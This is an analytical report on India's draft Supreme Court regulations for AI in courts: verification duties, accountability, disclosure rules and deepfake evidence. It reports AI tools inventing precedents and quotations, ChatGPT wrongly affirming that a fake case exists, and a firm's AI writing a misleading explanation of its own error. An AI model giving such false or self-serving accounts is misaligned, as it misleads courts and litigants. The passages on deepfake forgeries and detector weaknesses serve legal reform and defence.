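It is also unclear how far the rule extends. The Supreme Court applied it both to invented judgments and to invented paragraphs in real ones. The draft's definition of hallucination is wider and includes misstating what a precedent decided. Judges sometimes make this mistake too, and appeal courts correct it without declaring the whole decision void. If the stricter rule covered AI-assisted misreadings, a judgment could be void because a chatbot misstated a precedent, even though the same error by a judge would not make it void.

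### The duty to verify and its two exceptions

Regulation 8(3) treats AI output used in any court as advisory and requires "reasonable care" to verify its accuracy before anyone uses it. The sentence doesn't identify who must take that care. The exceptions refer to an officer, so the committee probably had judges and court staff in mind. Regulation 43(6) makes lawyers and litigants responsible for what they file.

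The first exception lets the officer responsible for a tool skip verification by recording reasons in writing. The draft does not limit those reasons. A judge could write that the tool had been accurate in the past, or that forty other cases were waiting, and regulation 8 would not rule out either reason.

This exception can hardly apply to precedents after the July judgment, in which the Supreme Court announced zero tolerance for citing AI-generated precedents without verification. The Draft Regulations are subject to other law, and written reasons would not justify relying on a case that does not exist. The separate checks that regulation 19 requires for transcripts and translations should also limit the exception. It would then apply mainly to summaries and research leads, where a judge can usually check the important points in the file.

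Skipping the check sometimes makes sense. If a family applies late at night for the release of a relative whom the police are holding unlawfully, a judge may reasonably use an unchecked AI summary of a long file to decide whether to hear the lawyers at once. The committee could limit the exception to such urgent interim steps and require a check the next day. It could also state that the exception does not cover citations, transcripts or translations.

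The second exception exempts purely administrative tools as a class, once the AI Secretariat has certified their "established reliability". The draft sets no figure for reliability. If a High Court's software issued 100,000 summonses a year and got 99.5% of them right, 500 would contain a mistake. A misspelt street name may only cause a delay, but someone who received the wrong hearing date could lose a case in their absence.

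The Secretariat could define "established reliability" as a maximum error rate and test for it by sampling. If staff check 300 randomly chosen summonses and find no mistakes, they can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 1%. For a limit of 0.1%, they would have to check about 3,000 and again find none. The Secretariat could set a stricter limit for dates and names than for formatting, and repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the software.

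### What reasonable care requires

Supreme Court Observer points out that the committee offers little guidance on what "reasonable care" means. Justice Sathaye's order in the Bombay case is more helpful. He welcomed AI as a research aid but expected its users to make sure the material is "really relevant, genuine and in existence". For a precedent, this involves finding the judgment and the quoted passage in an official or established law report, and reading enough of the judgment to see whether it supports the argument.

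Many people would check only that a judgment exists. In the Mumbai insolvency case, that check would have exposed only three of the six authorities for certain. A search for the fourth by its citation would have turned up a real judgment with a different name, and the other two would have passed. An English case that Justice Tilhari quotes had the same problem on a larger scale. A claimant and his solicitor put 45 citations before the High Court in London, and 18 were to cases that did not exist. Many of the real cases did not contain the words quoted from them or did not support the point for which they were cited.

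A failed search does not prove that a case is invented. In another English case that Justice Tilhari discusses, the solicitors' regulator listed about 27 authorities that it could not locate or match to an appellant's arguments. The judge thought two of the criticisms were mistaken. In one, the appellant had misspelt *Osborn* as "Osborne". A court should therefore ask for an explanation before it accuses anyone, as the High Court did with the trial judge in Vijayawada.

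Asking a chatbot to confirm its own answer does not verify it. In *Mata v. Avianca*, an American case from 2023, a lawyer asked ChatGPT whether an invented case was real, and it answered that it was. A senior colleague's approval may not be enough either. A footnote to the July judgment describes how a junior associate at the law firm Pinsent Masons accepted a statutory quotation that the firm's internal AI program had fabricated, and the supervising partners did not notice. When the High Court in London asked about the quotation, the firm sent a misleading explanation that the software had also produced.

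Proper checking is practical for most filings. If it takes five minutes to find a judgment and read the relevant passage, 20 citations take an hour and 40 minutes. A lawyer who cannot spare that time could cite fewer cases, which judges would probably welcome. A self-represented litigant may not have access to a paid database or know how to read a citation, so a court could reasonably expect less legal analysis from them. It could still expect them to produce a copy of any judgment they rely on, and Yasin would have discovered his problem as soon as he tried to do so.

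It is less clear whether judges must also verify the lawyers' citations. In July the Supreme Court observed that courts implicitly trust lawyers on precedents, and asked its readers to "imagine the hardship" if judges had to authenticate each one. That is fair for a busy trial court, but it does not excuse the appellate tribunal. If the bank's affidavit is right, no lawyer had vouched for the six authorities. An appeal body that repeats a lower court's authorities to support its own decision should at least look them up.

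Registries could do some of this work before a case reaches a judge. Law and Other Things, an Indian legal blog, argues for mandatory reform at the pre-filing stage. The draft already permits courts to use software to verify citations and find defects in new filings, so a registry could look up every citation automatically and return any filing with a citation it could not find. This would be a cheap way to catch invented cases, because it needs only a database of judgments and no generative AI.

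### How often the tools are wrong

Even a low error rate causes problems in a document with many citations. Suppose that 2% of an AI tool's citations are false and that the errors are independent. The chance that all 20 citations in a filing are correct is then 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67, so about a third of such filings would contain at least one false citation.

Checking only that each case exists would still leave errors in many filings. If that check caught half of the errors, as it roughly would have in the Mumbai case, the error rate would fall to 1% and the share of affected filings to 18%. Reading the cited passages as well might catch 95% of the errors, which would reduce the share of affected filings to about 2%.

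The assumption that errors are independent is probably wrong. The Vijayawada judge's order contained four false citations and the Mumbai tribunal's contained six, which suggests that errors cluster where nobody checks. At the same 2% rate, if each affected filing contained four false citations on average, only 10% of filings would be affected. That is better for the court as a whole but worse for the people in those cases, because much of the legal argument against them could be fictitious.

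The rate depends on the tool and on what counts as an error. In 2024 Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford University tested research products from the two largest American legal publishers with more than 200 questions. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it misstated the law or cited a source that did not support it. LexisNexis's product hallucinated on about 17% of the questions and Westlaw's on about 33%, although both searched real legal databases. AI models have improved much since then, and the questions concerned American law, so these numbers should not be applied to an Indian tool in 2026. The researchers' definition is still a good one for Indian courts to use in their own tests.

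Engineers usually measure transcription accuracy by *word error rate*, which is the number of words the program gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words in a correct transcript. A witness who speaks for an hour at 120 words a minute says 7,200 words, so a word error rate of 5% would mean about 360 mistakes. Most would be harmless, but the measure counts a missing "not" the same as a missing "well".

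An average rate for a language can also mislead. Speech recognition tends to do worse with background noise, regional accents and speakers who switch between languages, all of which are common in Indian trial courts. A rate measured on clear studio recordings in Hindi would be a poor guide to how well a tool transcribes a frightened witness who mixes Malayalam with English legal terms in a noisy courtroom. Courts should test the tools on their own recordings and separately count mistakes in names, numbers, dates and negatives.

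The Designated Officer who certifies a transcript needs at least as long as the testimony took to compare it properly with the recording, so one officer could not keep up with several busy courtrooms. Under an older safeguard in Indian criminal procedure, the court reads the evidence back to the witness. If the court does this on the same day from the machine's transcript, the witness can correct a wrong word while everybody still remembers the testimony.

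Translation is harder to measure, because two good translators will produce different sentences. Automatic scores compare the machine's version with a human one, and a translation can score well even if it reverses the meaning of a crucial clause. Legal phrases can also mislead when translated literally. "Leave granted" in a Supreme Court order means that the Court has given permission to appeal, but a litigant could read a literal Hindi translation as saying that a holiday has been approved.

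The direction of the translation affects how much harm a mistake can do. When software translates a judgment into Assamese, the English text remains authoritative, so an error may mislead the litigant but does not change the order. When it translates a witness's Gujarati statement into English for an appeal, the judges may be unable to read the original, so the translation effectively becomes their evidence. Full human verification is most valuable in the second situation, yet regulation 19 applies the same condition to both. The draft also sets no maximum error rate for translation or transcription.

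### Who answers for an error

Regulation 8(1) makes an officer who decides something with the help of AI exclusively accountable for the decision. The officer cannot excuse a "palpably incorrect, illegal, or harmful decision" by pointing to the tool's output, its opacity or a hallucination. The trial judge in Vijayawada gave almost exactly that explanation, and the High Court accepted it. Under the draft rules, a High Court could still consider her good faith in deciding how to treat her, but she would remain responsible.

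Being "accountable" under the draft means less than it sounds, because the draft sets no penalty for breaching regulation 8 and Indian law broadly protects judges from lawsuits over their judicial acts. In practice, a higher court may overturn a trial judge's decision and the High Court may take disciplinary action, but neither compensates a litigant for two lost years. In February the Supreme Court referred to a decision based on fake judgments as misconduct, but in July it called a judge's reliance on them a "serious lapse" and reserved "misconduct" for advocates who cite them without verification.

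Regulation 43(6) applies to lawyers and litigants if a document, pleading or piece of evidence they submit turns out to be false, misleading or inaccurate "by reason of its AI-generated character". The person who submitted it bears full responsibility and cannot use the nature of AI output as a defence. The court may make any order it thinks fit. Courts already impose costs for false citations, so the main change is to remove that defence. The wording may even make a penalty harder to justify, because a court would first have to find that AI caused the error. Justice Sathaye had only tick marks, repetition and a missing case as evidence of AI use. A rule against citing non-existent authorities, whatever their origin, would avoid that difficulty.

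The rule also leaves unclear who counts as "the person submitting". In the Supreme Court, only an advocate-on-record can file a case, but another lawyer may have written the petition and a third may argue it. On the natural reading, the advocate-on-record is responsible for a junior's invented precedent, which at least gives the person who signs a reason to check. The Bar Council may resolve this for disciplinary purposes, since the July judgment directed it to form a committee and propose guiding principles and penalties.

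A harder problem arises when the court makes the error. Suppose a district court's transcription software drops a "not" from a witness's answer, the Designated Officer certifies the transcript, and the losing party quotes it in an appeal. The appeal is inaccurate because of AI-generated text and, read literally, regulation 43(6) makes the litigant fully responsible for the error. A sensible judge would not impose a penalty, but the committee should still exempt official transcripts and translations, because litigants have to be able to rely on the court's own record.

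A more general objection is that the rules place the burden on the individuals with the least influence over the software. The developer and the court that approved the tool, not the district judge, choose the model, test it and decide how much training to offer, but regulation 8(1) places accountability "exclusively" on the officer. That could let an institution treat a recurring fault as a series of personal failures. It could also discourage careful judges from using good tools, because they would bear all the risk of a mistake and get little credit for the time saved.

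The committee can reasonably reply that regulation 46(4) would require court suppliers' contracts to provide for liability. Regulation 8(2) also requires the Appropriate Authority to document who is accountable for the operation of each system. But neither provision affects the developer of a public chatbot if that developer has no contract with any court. Regulation 53 preserves other legal remedies, so a litigant could try to sue the developer. It would be difficult, though, to prove that the chatbot's answer caused the loss when a judge or a lawyer could have checked it.

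Personal responsibility is also fair when errors are easy to check. Anyone with access to law reports can expose an invented citation in a few minutes, and a lawyer who is paid to make an argument should know whether its authorities exist. This argument is weaker for transcription and translation. A judge cannot replay every hour of testimony, and one who does not read Gujarati cannot check a translation from it. The court that approved the tool is better placed to prevent these errors, by testing the software and employing enough people to review its output.

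British regulators rely more on the design of the service. The July judgment describes how the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which supervises solicitors in England and Wales, authorised an AI-driven law firm called Garfield Law in 2025. Named solicitors are responsible for everything the system produces, much as an Indian officer would be. But the regulator also checked the firm's quality controls, requires insurance to protect clients, and noted that the system would not be able to propose case law, because that is a high-risk task for language models. An Indian court could similarly approve a drafting tool that inserts a citation only after finding the judgment in an official database. Such a tool would not have given the trial judge in Vijayawada the four invented precedents.

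## When the use of AI must be disclosed

Regulation 43 of the Supreme Court of India's draft would create two disclosure duties. Courts would have to tell the parties when an AI tool "materially assists" in handling their case. Lawyers and litigants would have to declare any AI assistance, however slight, with a document, pleading or piece of evidence. In both cases, people who did not use the tool would know that there may be an error to look for.

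### What courts would tell the parties

Under regulation 43(1), a court must inform the parties "in a timely and accessible manner" if an AI tool materially assists in case management, document analysis or judicial administration and this may affect the conduct of their proceedings. The court would have to disclose the use of software that moves a bail application down the list, or of a one-page AI-generated summary that the judge reads in place of the file. It probably would not have to disclose the use of a program that fills names into a standard summons.

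Regulation 43(2) applies the duty to every permitted use listed in regulation 19, which adds legal research. Neither list includes drafting judicial orders. A judge who used an approved tool to write an order could therefore argue that regulation 43(1) did not require telling the parties, although the losing side would want to know about this use more than most others.

The second half of regulation 43(3) is wider, requiring courts to declare "any Court-initiated AI use in any Court process" in the format of Annexure II, with no mention of material assistance. Under a literal reading, a High Court that used AI to prepare 100,000 summonses a year would have to make 100,000 declarations. Perhaps the committee meant regulation 43(1) to cover notice to the parties and Annexure II to be a record for the court's own file, but it did not specify who would receive the Annexure II declaration.

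The timing of the notice matters more than its form. A lawyer who learns before a bail hearing that the judge has an AI-generated summary can ask to see it and point out what it omits. A note at the end of the order would come too late for that. The committee could require notice before the hearing. It could also let the parties see any summary of their own file, since regulation 43(1) gives them no right to the output.

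In Canada, the Federal Court's *Interim Principles and Guidelines on the Court's Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rule out using AI to make judgments and orders unless the court first consults the public.

### What lawyers and litigants would declare

Under the first half of regulation 43(3), a party or lawyer who uses an AI tool "in the preparation or submission" of a document must disclose the document's "AI-assisted character" when filing it. The disclosure must be made in a "duly executed declaration or certificate" that follows Annexure I.

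The committee does not appear to have published either annexure. The Chartered Accountants Association, Surat (CAAS, 2026) complained on 11 June that it was being asked to comment on the requirement without having seen the forms. Its members represent taxpayers before tax tribunals and would have to sign these declarations. CAAS wants the committee to publish the forms for a further short consultation and to make them concise check-box declarations.

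How much work disclosure involves will depend largely on the wording of Annexure I. The form could take a few seconds if lawyers only have to tick a box, or an hour if they have to list every tool, the paragraphs it affected and the checks on each. "Duly executed" might mean signed or sworn as an affidavit, for which the lawyer has to find someone authorised to take oaths.

Regulation 43(4) lets the court ask which AI system the filer used, what kind of help it gave and how much, and what the filer did to verify the output. This power covers any "AI-assisted submission", so a lawyer who denied using AI could argue that the court had no basis for asking. The Federal Court of Australia's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Practice Note (GPN-AI)* (2026) avoids this problem because a person must tell the court "if (and how)" they used generative AI whenever the court requires it.

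The court's questions could also reach confidential material, since a lawyer's prompts to a chatbot may reveal which weakness in the client's case worried the lawyer most. *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) reports that the Canadian province's proposed rules let the judge decide whether prompts must be disclosed, because they may reveal strategy and are arguably privileged. A party who withholds them may be unable to use the evidence. The Indian draft does not mention prompts. Lawyers can usually describe the help a tool gave without disclosing their prompts, and the committee could add a sentence confirming that such a description is enough.

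### What counts as "AI-assisted"

The draft does not define "AI-assisted". On the wording of regulation 43(3), a document is AI-assisted if its author used an AI tool at any point while preparing or filing it, even if none of the tool's output remains in the text. Supreme Court Observer finds it unclear whether the duty to disclose covers only generative AI or also translation, transcription and grammar suggestions. The draft's definition of an AI Tool supports the wider reading because it includes research and translation software.

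Whether a lawyer must disclose the use of a spelling checker depends on how the program works. An older program that compares each word with a dictionary contains no AI, so the lawyer has nothing to declare. A newer one may use a trained model to suggest changes to grammar and style, which makes it an AI Tool under the draft rules. Accepting one comma from it would make the whole petition AI-assisted. Both kinds mark words with a coloured line, and the lawyer probably doesn't know which kind they are using.

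If a client describes events in Gujarati and the lawyer uses a translation program to prepare the English version for filing, the lawyer must declare it. This declaration is useful because the other side will know to ask for the original. The regulation would be more useful if it also required the lawyer to file the original and name the person who checked the translation.

A lawyer searching for the deadline for an appeal may read an AI summary above the search results, then open and cite the statute. The petition contains nothing that the AI wrote, but the lawyer has arguably used an AI tool to prepare it. No court could enforce a duty to declare this, because the lawyer did not ask for the summary and may not remember it when signing the form a week later.

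Any reasonable reading of the draft rules would require disclosure of a petition drafted by a chatbot, which is the use the committee most obviously had in mind. But unless Annexure I asks for details, the declaration would look exactly like one for a petition in which AI had only corrected a comma.

### A habeas corpus petition filed at midnight

A habeas corpus petition asks a court to release someone whom the authorities are holding unlawfully. Lawyers often have only a few hours to prepare one. Supreme Court Observer asks whether the declaration would become a routine formality in such cases or another reason for the registry to object to the filing.

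Suppose the police take a man from his home in the evening and do not tell his family where he is. In a phone call in Malayalam, his wife tells a lawyer what happened. Software transcribes and translates the call, and a chatbot turns the translation into a petition. The lawyer corrects the draft and files it electronically at midnight.

Regulation 43(3) requires the declaration "at the time of submission" and has no exception for urgent cases. If the lawyer forgets it, the registry might treat the petition as defective and not list it until the lawyer adds the declaration, while the man remains in custody. The verification rule in the definition of generative AI is a bigger obstacle because it relies on a "designated centralised mechanism", which the draft does not require to operate at night or finish within a set time.

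Indian courts have traditionally been much more flexible about habeas corpus petitions, and the Supreme Court once treated a prisoner's letter as one. A Chief Justice could use the power in regulation 56 to relax the declaration requirement for all such petitions in advance, but it would be safer for the committee to write an exception into regulation 43. The lawyer could include one line stating that AI had helped to translate and draft the petition, and file the full form within two working days. The registry would have to list the petition in the meantime.

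That one line is worth keeping because the court may have to act before the police reply, when nobody on the other side has checked the facts. A mistranslated place name could send the court's order to the wrong police station.

### Whether lawyers should have to declare it

SCAORA wants the committee to drop the lawyers' duty altogether. Bar and Bench's *SCAORA seeks removal of mandatory AI disclosure requirement for lawyers* sets out its reasons:

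1. The Advocates Act, 1961 and the Supreme Court Rules, 2013 already make advocates personally responsible for the accuracy of every filing.
2. A declaration would therefore add nothing to their responsibility.
3. Routine disclosure would be impractical.
4. It could also prejudice litigants or influence the judge.

The first point is correct, and regulation 43(6) would make the same responsibility explicit for AI-generated errors. But the second is not decisive, because a declaration can help the judge and the other side know where to look, even if it does not change who is responsible. The argument also leaves out people who represent themselves, who do not have an advocate's professional duties. Canada's Federal Court considered this when it wrote its rule and decided it would be unfair to place extra AI duties only on them.

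The fear of prejudice is reasonable because a Supreme Court bench has already criticised the use of AI to draft petitions. A lawyer might therefore hesitate to admit to it on the first page. The draft contains no assurance that judges will treat a declaration neutrally. Such an assurance could not control a judge's private views, but it would give a litigant something to rely on if the judge criticised the use of AI itself.

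SCAORA's alternative is to amend the certificate that accompanies a special leave petition, which is a request for the Supreme Court's permission to appeal. The advocate would certify that they had personally verified every citation, precedent and statute. This addresses false citations, the problem that has embarrassed the courts, whether or not the lawyer used AI. But it would not help detect mistranslated statements, and it would not apply in trial courts. Certification has also not ended the problem in Ontario, which already requires lawyers to certify their citations. Justice Peter Lauwers, who chairs the committee that proposed the province's new rules, told Wilbur that invented citations and AI-edited quotations were the most common AI problems on appeal.

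Justice Prathiba M. Singh of the Delhi High Court also doubts that India needs disclosure rules yet. In August she predicted that declarations would become "templated affidavits", according to Thyagarajan's *AI disclosure will make lawyers' lives difficult*. She noted that lawyers must already make their documents searchable and file them electronically, and said the opposing party was likely to expose false material anyway. Her prediction about templates is convincing, because a busy office will put the same sentence in every petition if that is safest. But opponents are less likely to expose false material when they have no lawyer or have not yet appeared.

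CAAS would keep the duty but narrow it. Lawyers and litigants would have to disclose AI use only when it had generated the substantive content of a filing. The rule would expressly exclude grammar, formatting, search, transcription and translation if the filer had verified the result. CAAS argues that otherwise almost every filing in India would need a certificate, which would make the certificates meaningless. Registries would also gain a new reason to reject filings.

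Suppose lawyers file 1,000 petitions and use some AI tool for 900 of them. A chatbot wrote the argument in 100 of the 900, and ten of those 100 contain an invented precedent. Under the broad duty, the judge receives 900 declarations, and one in 90 of these petitions has an invented precedent, which is hardly better than the one in 100 expected from choosing petitions at random. With a threshold, the judge receives 100 declarations, and one in ten of these petitions has an invented precedent.

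The example assumes that lawyers apply the threshold honestly. A lawyer who rewrites half of a chatbot's draft can easily conclude that the substance is now their own. If half of the 100 lawyers did so, the judge would probably miss about five of the ten bad petitions. The best reason for a broad duty is that "did you use AI?" is easier to answer than "did AI generate the substance?" A broad duty could also deter careless use, because a lawyer who has to sign a declaration may reread the draft first.

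A better threshold would name particular uses. The committee could exempt spelling, grammar, formatting and ordinary searches, and require a declaration for AI-generated text and for any machine translation or transcript of a person's evidence. CAAS's exclusion goes too far on translation and transcription. The filer may believe they have verified a translation, but the judge and the opposing party cannot detect an error in it from the English text alone. Separate boxes for drafting, translation and transcription would also help judges decide what to check.

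### Rules in Canada, Australia and England

Supreme Court Observer wrote that England and Wales, Australia and parts of Canada generally do not make disclosure a procedural requirement. That is broadly true of lawyers' written arguments in England and Australia, but Canada's Federal Court has required declarations since 20 December 2023.

Canada's Federal Court revised its disclosure rule on 7 May 2024. Under its notice, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Court Proceedings* (2024), a document that contains AI-generated content must say so in its first paragraph and may identify the paragraphs that contain it. The duty applies when AI's role "resembles that of a co-author". A person who uses AI only for suggestions or criticism, and then makes the changes by hand, need not declare it. Under the notice, judges will not draw an adverse inference from a declaration alone.

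Few lawyers or litigants complied with the Canadian court's notice at first. *Fed. Ct. judges take to YouTube to address bar's & litigants' non-disclosure* (Schmitz, 2024) reported that the court had received two declarations by November 2024, in a year when it expected 24,000 cases. If lawyers or litigants had used generative AI in only one case in a hundred, the court should have received about 200. In June 2025 the court warned that ignoring the notice could lead to an order for costs, according to Bennett Jones' *Update Requirements and Guidelines From Canadian Regulators*. The early figures are a warning for India because compliance was low even though the Canadian duty was narrower than regulation 43(3) and came with a promise of neutrality.

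The court responded with videos explaining the rule. Justice Alan Diner said that grammar checkers and legal research software did not require a declaration, but that asking generative AI for the leading cases did, even if a human then confirmed that the cases existed. He also regarded AI translation as co-authorship. The distinction between legal research software and generative AI has become harder to apply now that many research products include generative AI.

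Australia's Federal Court requires disclosure mainly for evidence. Under its practice note of 16 April 2026, a person must state at the start of a document if they used generative AI to analyse information on which a witness relies, to create images or recordings for the court, or in any other way that could affect whether the court admits the evidence or how the court uses it. Pleadings and written arguments need no routine declaration, but the responsible person must confirm that the authorities exist and support the argument. Everyone should also be ready to tell the court which tool they used, how and why. Australia's family court has similar expectations, including that users explain how they checked the output, according to Hall & Wilcox's *Federal Circuit and Family Court of Australia issues Practice Direction*.

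England and Wales is still considering proposals from the Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts. The council's interim report of February 2026 proposed that lawyers need not declare AI use in pleadings or written arguments if the document names the lawyer who takes professional responsibility for it, according to Legal Futures' *CJC calls for declaration about AI use in drafting witness statements*. This is close to SCAORA's position. The council's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026) would also exempt spell checking and transcription.

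The Council's final recommendations, reported at the end of October, include declarations of the use of AI to prepare witness statements and expert reports (Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026)). They would need a new practice direction, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*.

The table applies these rules and proposals to the four examples above. Some answers are inferences because the texts do not mention every use.

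| Use | Draft regulation 43(3) | CAAS's proposal | Canada's Federal Court | Australia's Federal Court | England and Wales (proposals) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling checker | Yes, if it uses AI | No | No | Not routinely | No |
| Machine translation of a client's statement | Yes | No, if verified | Yes | If it could affect the evidence | Probably, in a witness statement |
| Search engine's AI summary | Arguably | No, if verified | If it supplied content, such as a list of cases | Not routinely | Not for pleadings |
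| Petition drafted by a chatbot | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the court asks | No, if a named lawyer takes responsibility |

The Indian draft's disclosure requirement is the broadest of these. Australia and England focus on evidence, where an undisclosed tool could change a witness's account and the reader would have no independent way to find out.

### The Chief Justice's call for model guidelines

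Speaking in Hyderabad on 21 November 2026, Chief Justice Surya Kant asked the Commonwealth Legal Education Association to write model guidelines for legal researchers on disclosing their use of AI. Law schools and journals in Commonwealth countries could then adapt these to their own needs. His suggestion did not concern court filings or change the Draft Regulations. Business Standard's *CJI Surya Kant calls for guidelines on AI use* (2026) gives the fuller account. The Pioneer's *CJI Surya Kant calls for AI disclosure rules, mandatory legal aid* gives the association a different name and refers more broadly to "legal work", which could suggest that the request covered lawyers' work in court.

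His warning to universities against treating AI detection software as proof of misconduct is still relevant to regulation 43. He cited a 2023 study in which seven detectors wrongly flagged more than three in five essays by non-native English speakers. Detectors may have improved since then, but many Indian lawyers also write in English as a second or third language. A registry that used such software to find undeclared AI use could wrongly accuse lawyers of hiding it.

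The Chief Justice also argued that banning AI tools would lead people to hide their use, and praised Singapore's courts for allowing the tools while holding users fully responsible for what they file. Singapore's 2024 guide does not require court users to declare that they used generative AI unless the court asks. The Chief Justice recommended that researchers disclose "any material assistance". Regulation 43(1) uses a similar test for courts, but regulation 43(3) does not extend it to lawyers.

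## Deepfakes and AI-generated evidence

A *deepfake* is a realistic image, video or audio recording made or altered with AI, usually to show a real person saying or doing something they never said or did. In November 2026 Jagran listed deepfake evidence among the serious questions AI raises for Indian courts. The word does not appear in any of the 57 regulations in the Supreme Court of India's draft, though the two unpublished annexures might use it. The committee instead covers deepfakes through rules on Synthetic Data, AI output as evidence and generative AI, and through a proposed verification authority.

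### What the draft requires

Under regulation 43(5), anyone who uses Synthetic Data in a case must tell the court, in a form that the Appropriate Authority would prescribe. Regulation 3(1)(zi) defines Synthetic Data as audio, images, video or text that an AI System has generated or modified, and that "mimics statistical properties of real data" without coming directly from real events or people. Regulation 20(1)(h) bans submitting AI output "as an independent source of evidence" without fully disclosing that AI generated it.

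The definition of generative AI in regulation 3(1)(y) contains a stricter rule, which requires central verification as well as disclosure. Mishra and colleagues want the committee to move rules like this out of the definitions, where a lawyer checking what to file is unlikely to look for them.

The rule's wording is a bigger problem than its location. A woman who asks a court to order the removal of a deepfake of herself has to show the judge the deepfake. She probably doesn't know who made it or with what program, so she cannot disclose its origin, and she would have to wait for verification while other people copied the video. The committee could limit the rule to people who offer the material as true.

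The rules also probably could not keep evidence out of a trial. Other laws take precedence over Regulation 54, and an Act of Parliament governs the admissibility of evidence. If a recording is admissible under the Act but nobody disclosed its AI origin, the court could penalise the person who filed it but probably could not exclude the recording for non-disclosure alone.

### Reconstructions, enhanced recordings and forgeries

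Parties openly present some evidence as AI-generated. An engineer might use AI to animate a road accident from skid marks and vehicle damage. The International Bar Association's *Actual intelligence v artificial intelligence* gives other examples, such as prosecutors who used AI software to interpret mixed DNA samples. Everybody in court knows that a machine produced the result, so the dispute is about whether it is right.

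The draft adds little to that dispute, because regulation 20(1)(h) sets no further test once a party has disclosed the AI output. National Law University, Jodhpur's *Recommendation on the Draft Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts* (2026) objects that evidence can be inaccurate or fabricated even when properly disclosed. It proposes that the evidence should also meet the ordinary standards of authenticity and reliability, with independent verification where appropriate.

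The university also notes that regulation 2 does not mention police forces, tax authorities or forensic laboratories, whose AI output may reach the court as evidence. The disclosure rule in regulation 43(5) partly fills this gap, since it applies to "any person" and the prosecution is a party. But disclosure would not reveal how often a tool is wrong. In 2022 Delhi Police told the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, that it treated a facial recognition score above 80% as a positive match. A judge could easily mistake that score, which is the software's measure of how similar two faces are, for the probability that they belong to the same person.

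AI enhancement can make a recording of a real event unreliable. In *State of Washington v. Puloka*, a 2024 American murder case, the defence offered a phone video that an expert had sharpened with AI. The judge excluded it, partly because forensic video analysts did not accept the technique. Such software fills in missing detail with what is likely to be there, which can mislead a court that must decide whether a dark shape is a gun.

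Many phones now process every photograph with AI, and it is unclear whether the results are Synthetic Data, because AI has modified the photograph but the camera did collect it from a real event. If modification by AI is enough to make a file Synthetic Data, almost every phone photograph of a cracked wall or a dented car needs a declaration. But if anything collected from a real event is excluded, a forger who replaces one sentence in a recording of a genuine 20-minute phone call could argue that the file is not Synthetic Data. India's government faced a similar problem when it amended its rules for online platforms in February 2026. Those rules cover altered material that looks real, but exempt good-faith editing such as colour correction and noise reduction. The committee could use the same distinction.

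Forgeries are the hardest to deal with. The obvious objection to regulation 43(5) is that it catches only honest people, because anyone who submits a forgery has every reason to keep quiet. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a federal case in Texas in which a disclosure form would not have stopped a confidential informant from giving the government fabricated audiovisual material. The material was convincing enough to get someone indicted, though nobody has established that AI produced it. The government later dropped the case without explanation, and the truth came out in open court only when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice.

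The duty still has some value, because a lawyer who must sign a statement about a recording is more likely to ask the client where it came from, and a false statement gives the court clear grounds for punishment if the forgery comes to light. But Regulation 43(5) applies even if the user does not know that the material is synthetic, so a shopkeeper who files a voice message that a relative forwarded on WhatsApp would break the rule if it turned out to be fake. A fairer rule would require people to disclose only what they know or would have learned by asking reasonable questions.

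### What a section 63 certificate shows

The Bharatiya Sakshya Adhiniyam, 2023, replaced the colonial Evidence Act as India's evidence statute on 1 July 2024. Section 63 lets a party prove the contents of an electronic record with a printout or copy if a certificate accompanies it. In *Arjun Panditrao Khotkar* (2020), decided under the equivalent section of the old Act, the Supreme Court held that the certificate is mandatory unless the party produces the original device and its owner testifies.

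The person in charge of the device signs one part of the certificate and an expert signs the other. They identify the record and the device, explain how they produced the copy, and confirm that the device was in regular use and working properly. They also give the file's *hash*, a short string of characters that a program calculates from the file's contents. Any change to the file changes the hash, so the court can check that it has the same file as the signatories.

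The certificate does not show whether the events in the recording took place. If a man clones his business partner's voice on a laptop and sends the audio to his brother's phone, the brother can truthfully certify that his phone works and that the file has a particular hash, and the expert can confirm the hash. Because the Act lets both signatories certify to the best of their knowledge and belief, the forgery would then have a valid-looking certificate without either of them lying.

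In *Anvar P.V. v. P.K. Basheer* (2014), the Supreme Court explained that courts consider whether an electronic record is genuine only after a party has properly produced it, and can then seek the opinion of an official examiner of electronic evidence. The Court's older decisions on tape recordings require the party to identify the speakers, rule out tampering and show that somebody kept the tape safely. Those tests suit voice clones fairly well because they depend on the recording's history as well as how it sounds. Adding a question about AI to the certificate would also help, but Parliament would have to do this because the form is part of the Act.

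### How well people and software detect fakes

People are not good at telling AI-generated voices and pictures from real ones. In a 2025 experiment by Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid, listeners judged an AI clone of a voice to be the same person as the original about 80% of the time, and correctly recognised an AI voice as artificial only about 60% of the time. Microsoft researchers found much the same for pictures that year. In their online quiz, more than 12,500 people made about 287,000 judgments and were right 62% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

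Judges do catch clumsy deepfakes, but better ones would not have the same flaws. In 2025, the judge in *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a California housing dispute, noticed that a witness in a video had a flat voice and kept repeating the same expressions. She concluded that the video was a deepfake and threw out the case.

Software detects deepfakes better than people do, but it is less reliable outside the laboratory. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), Nuria Chandra and colleagues collected deepfakes that had circulated online in 52 languages. Open-source detectors scored 45% to 50% lower on this material than on earlier benchmarks. The best commercial products correctly classified about 78% of videos, 82% of images and 89% of audio recordings. The programs that make deepfakes have improved since, so a court should not assume that a detector that did well on this test would do as well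 today. In October 2026, OpenAI and Meta warned American courts about deepfake evidence, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026).

Even a good detector would mislead a court that used it on every recording. If parties filed 1,000 recordings, 20 of them fake, a detector that catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 10% of genuine recordings would flag 18 fakes and 98 genuine recordings.

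| | Flagged as fake | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Genuine | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 116 | 884 | 1,000 |

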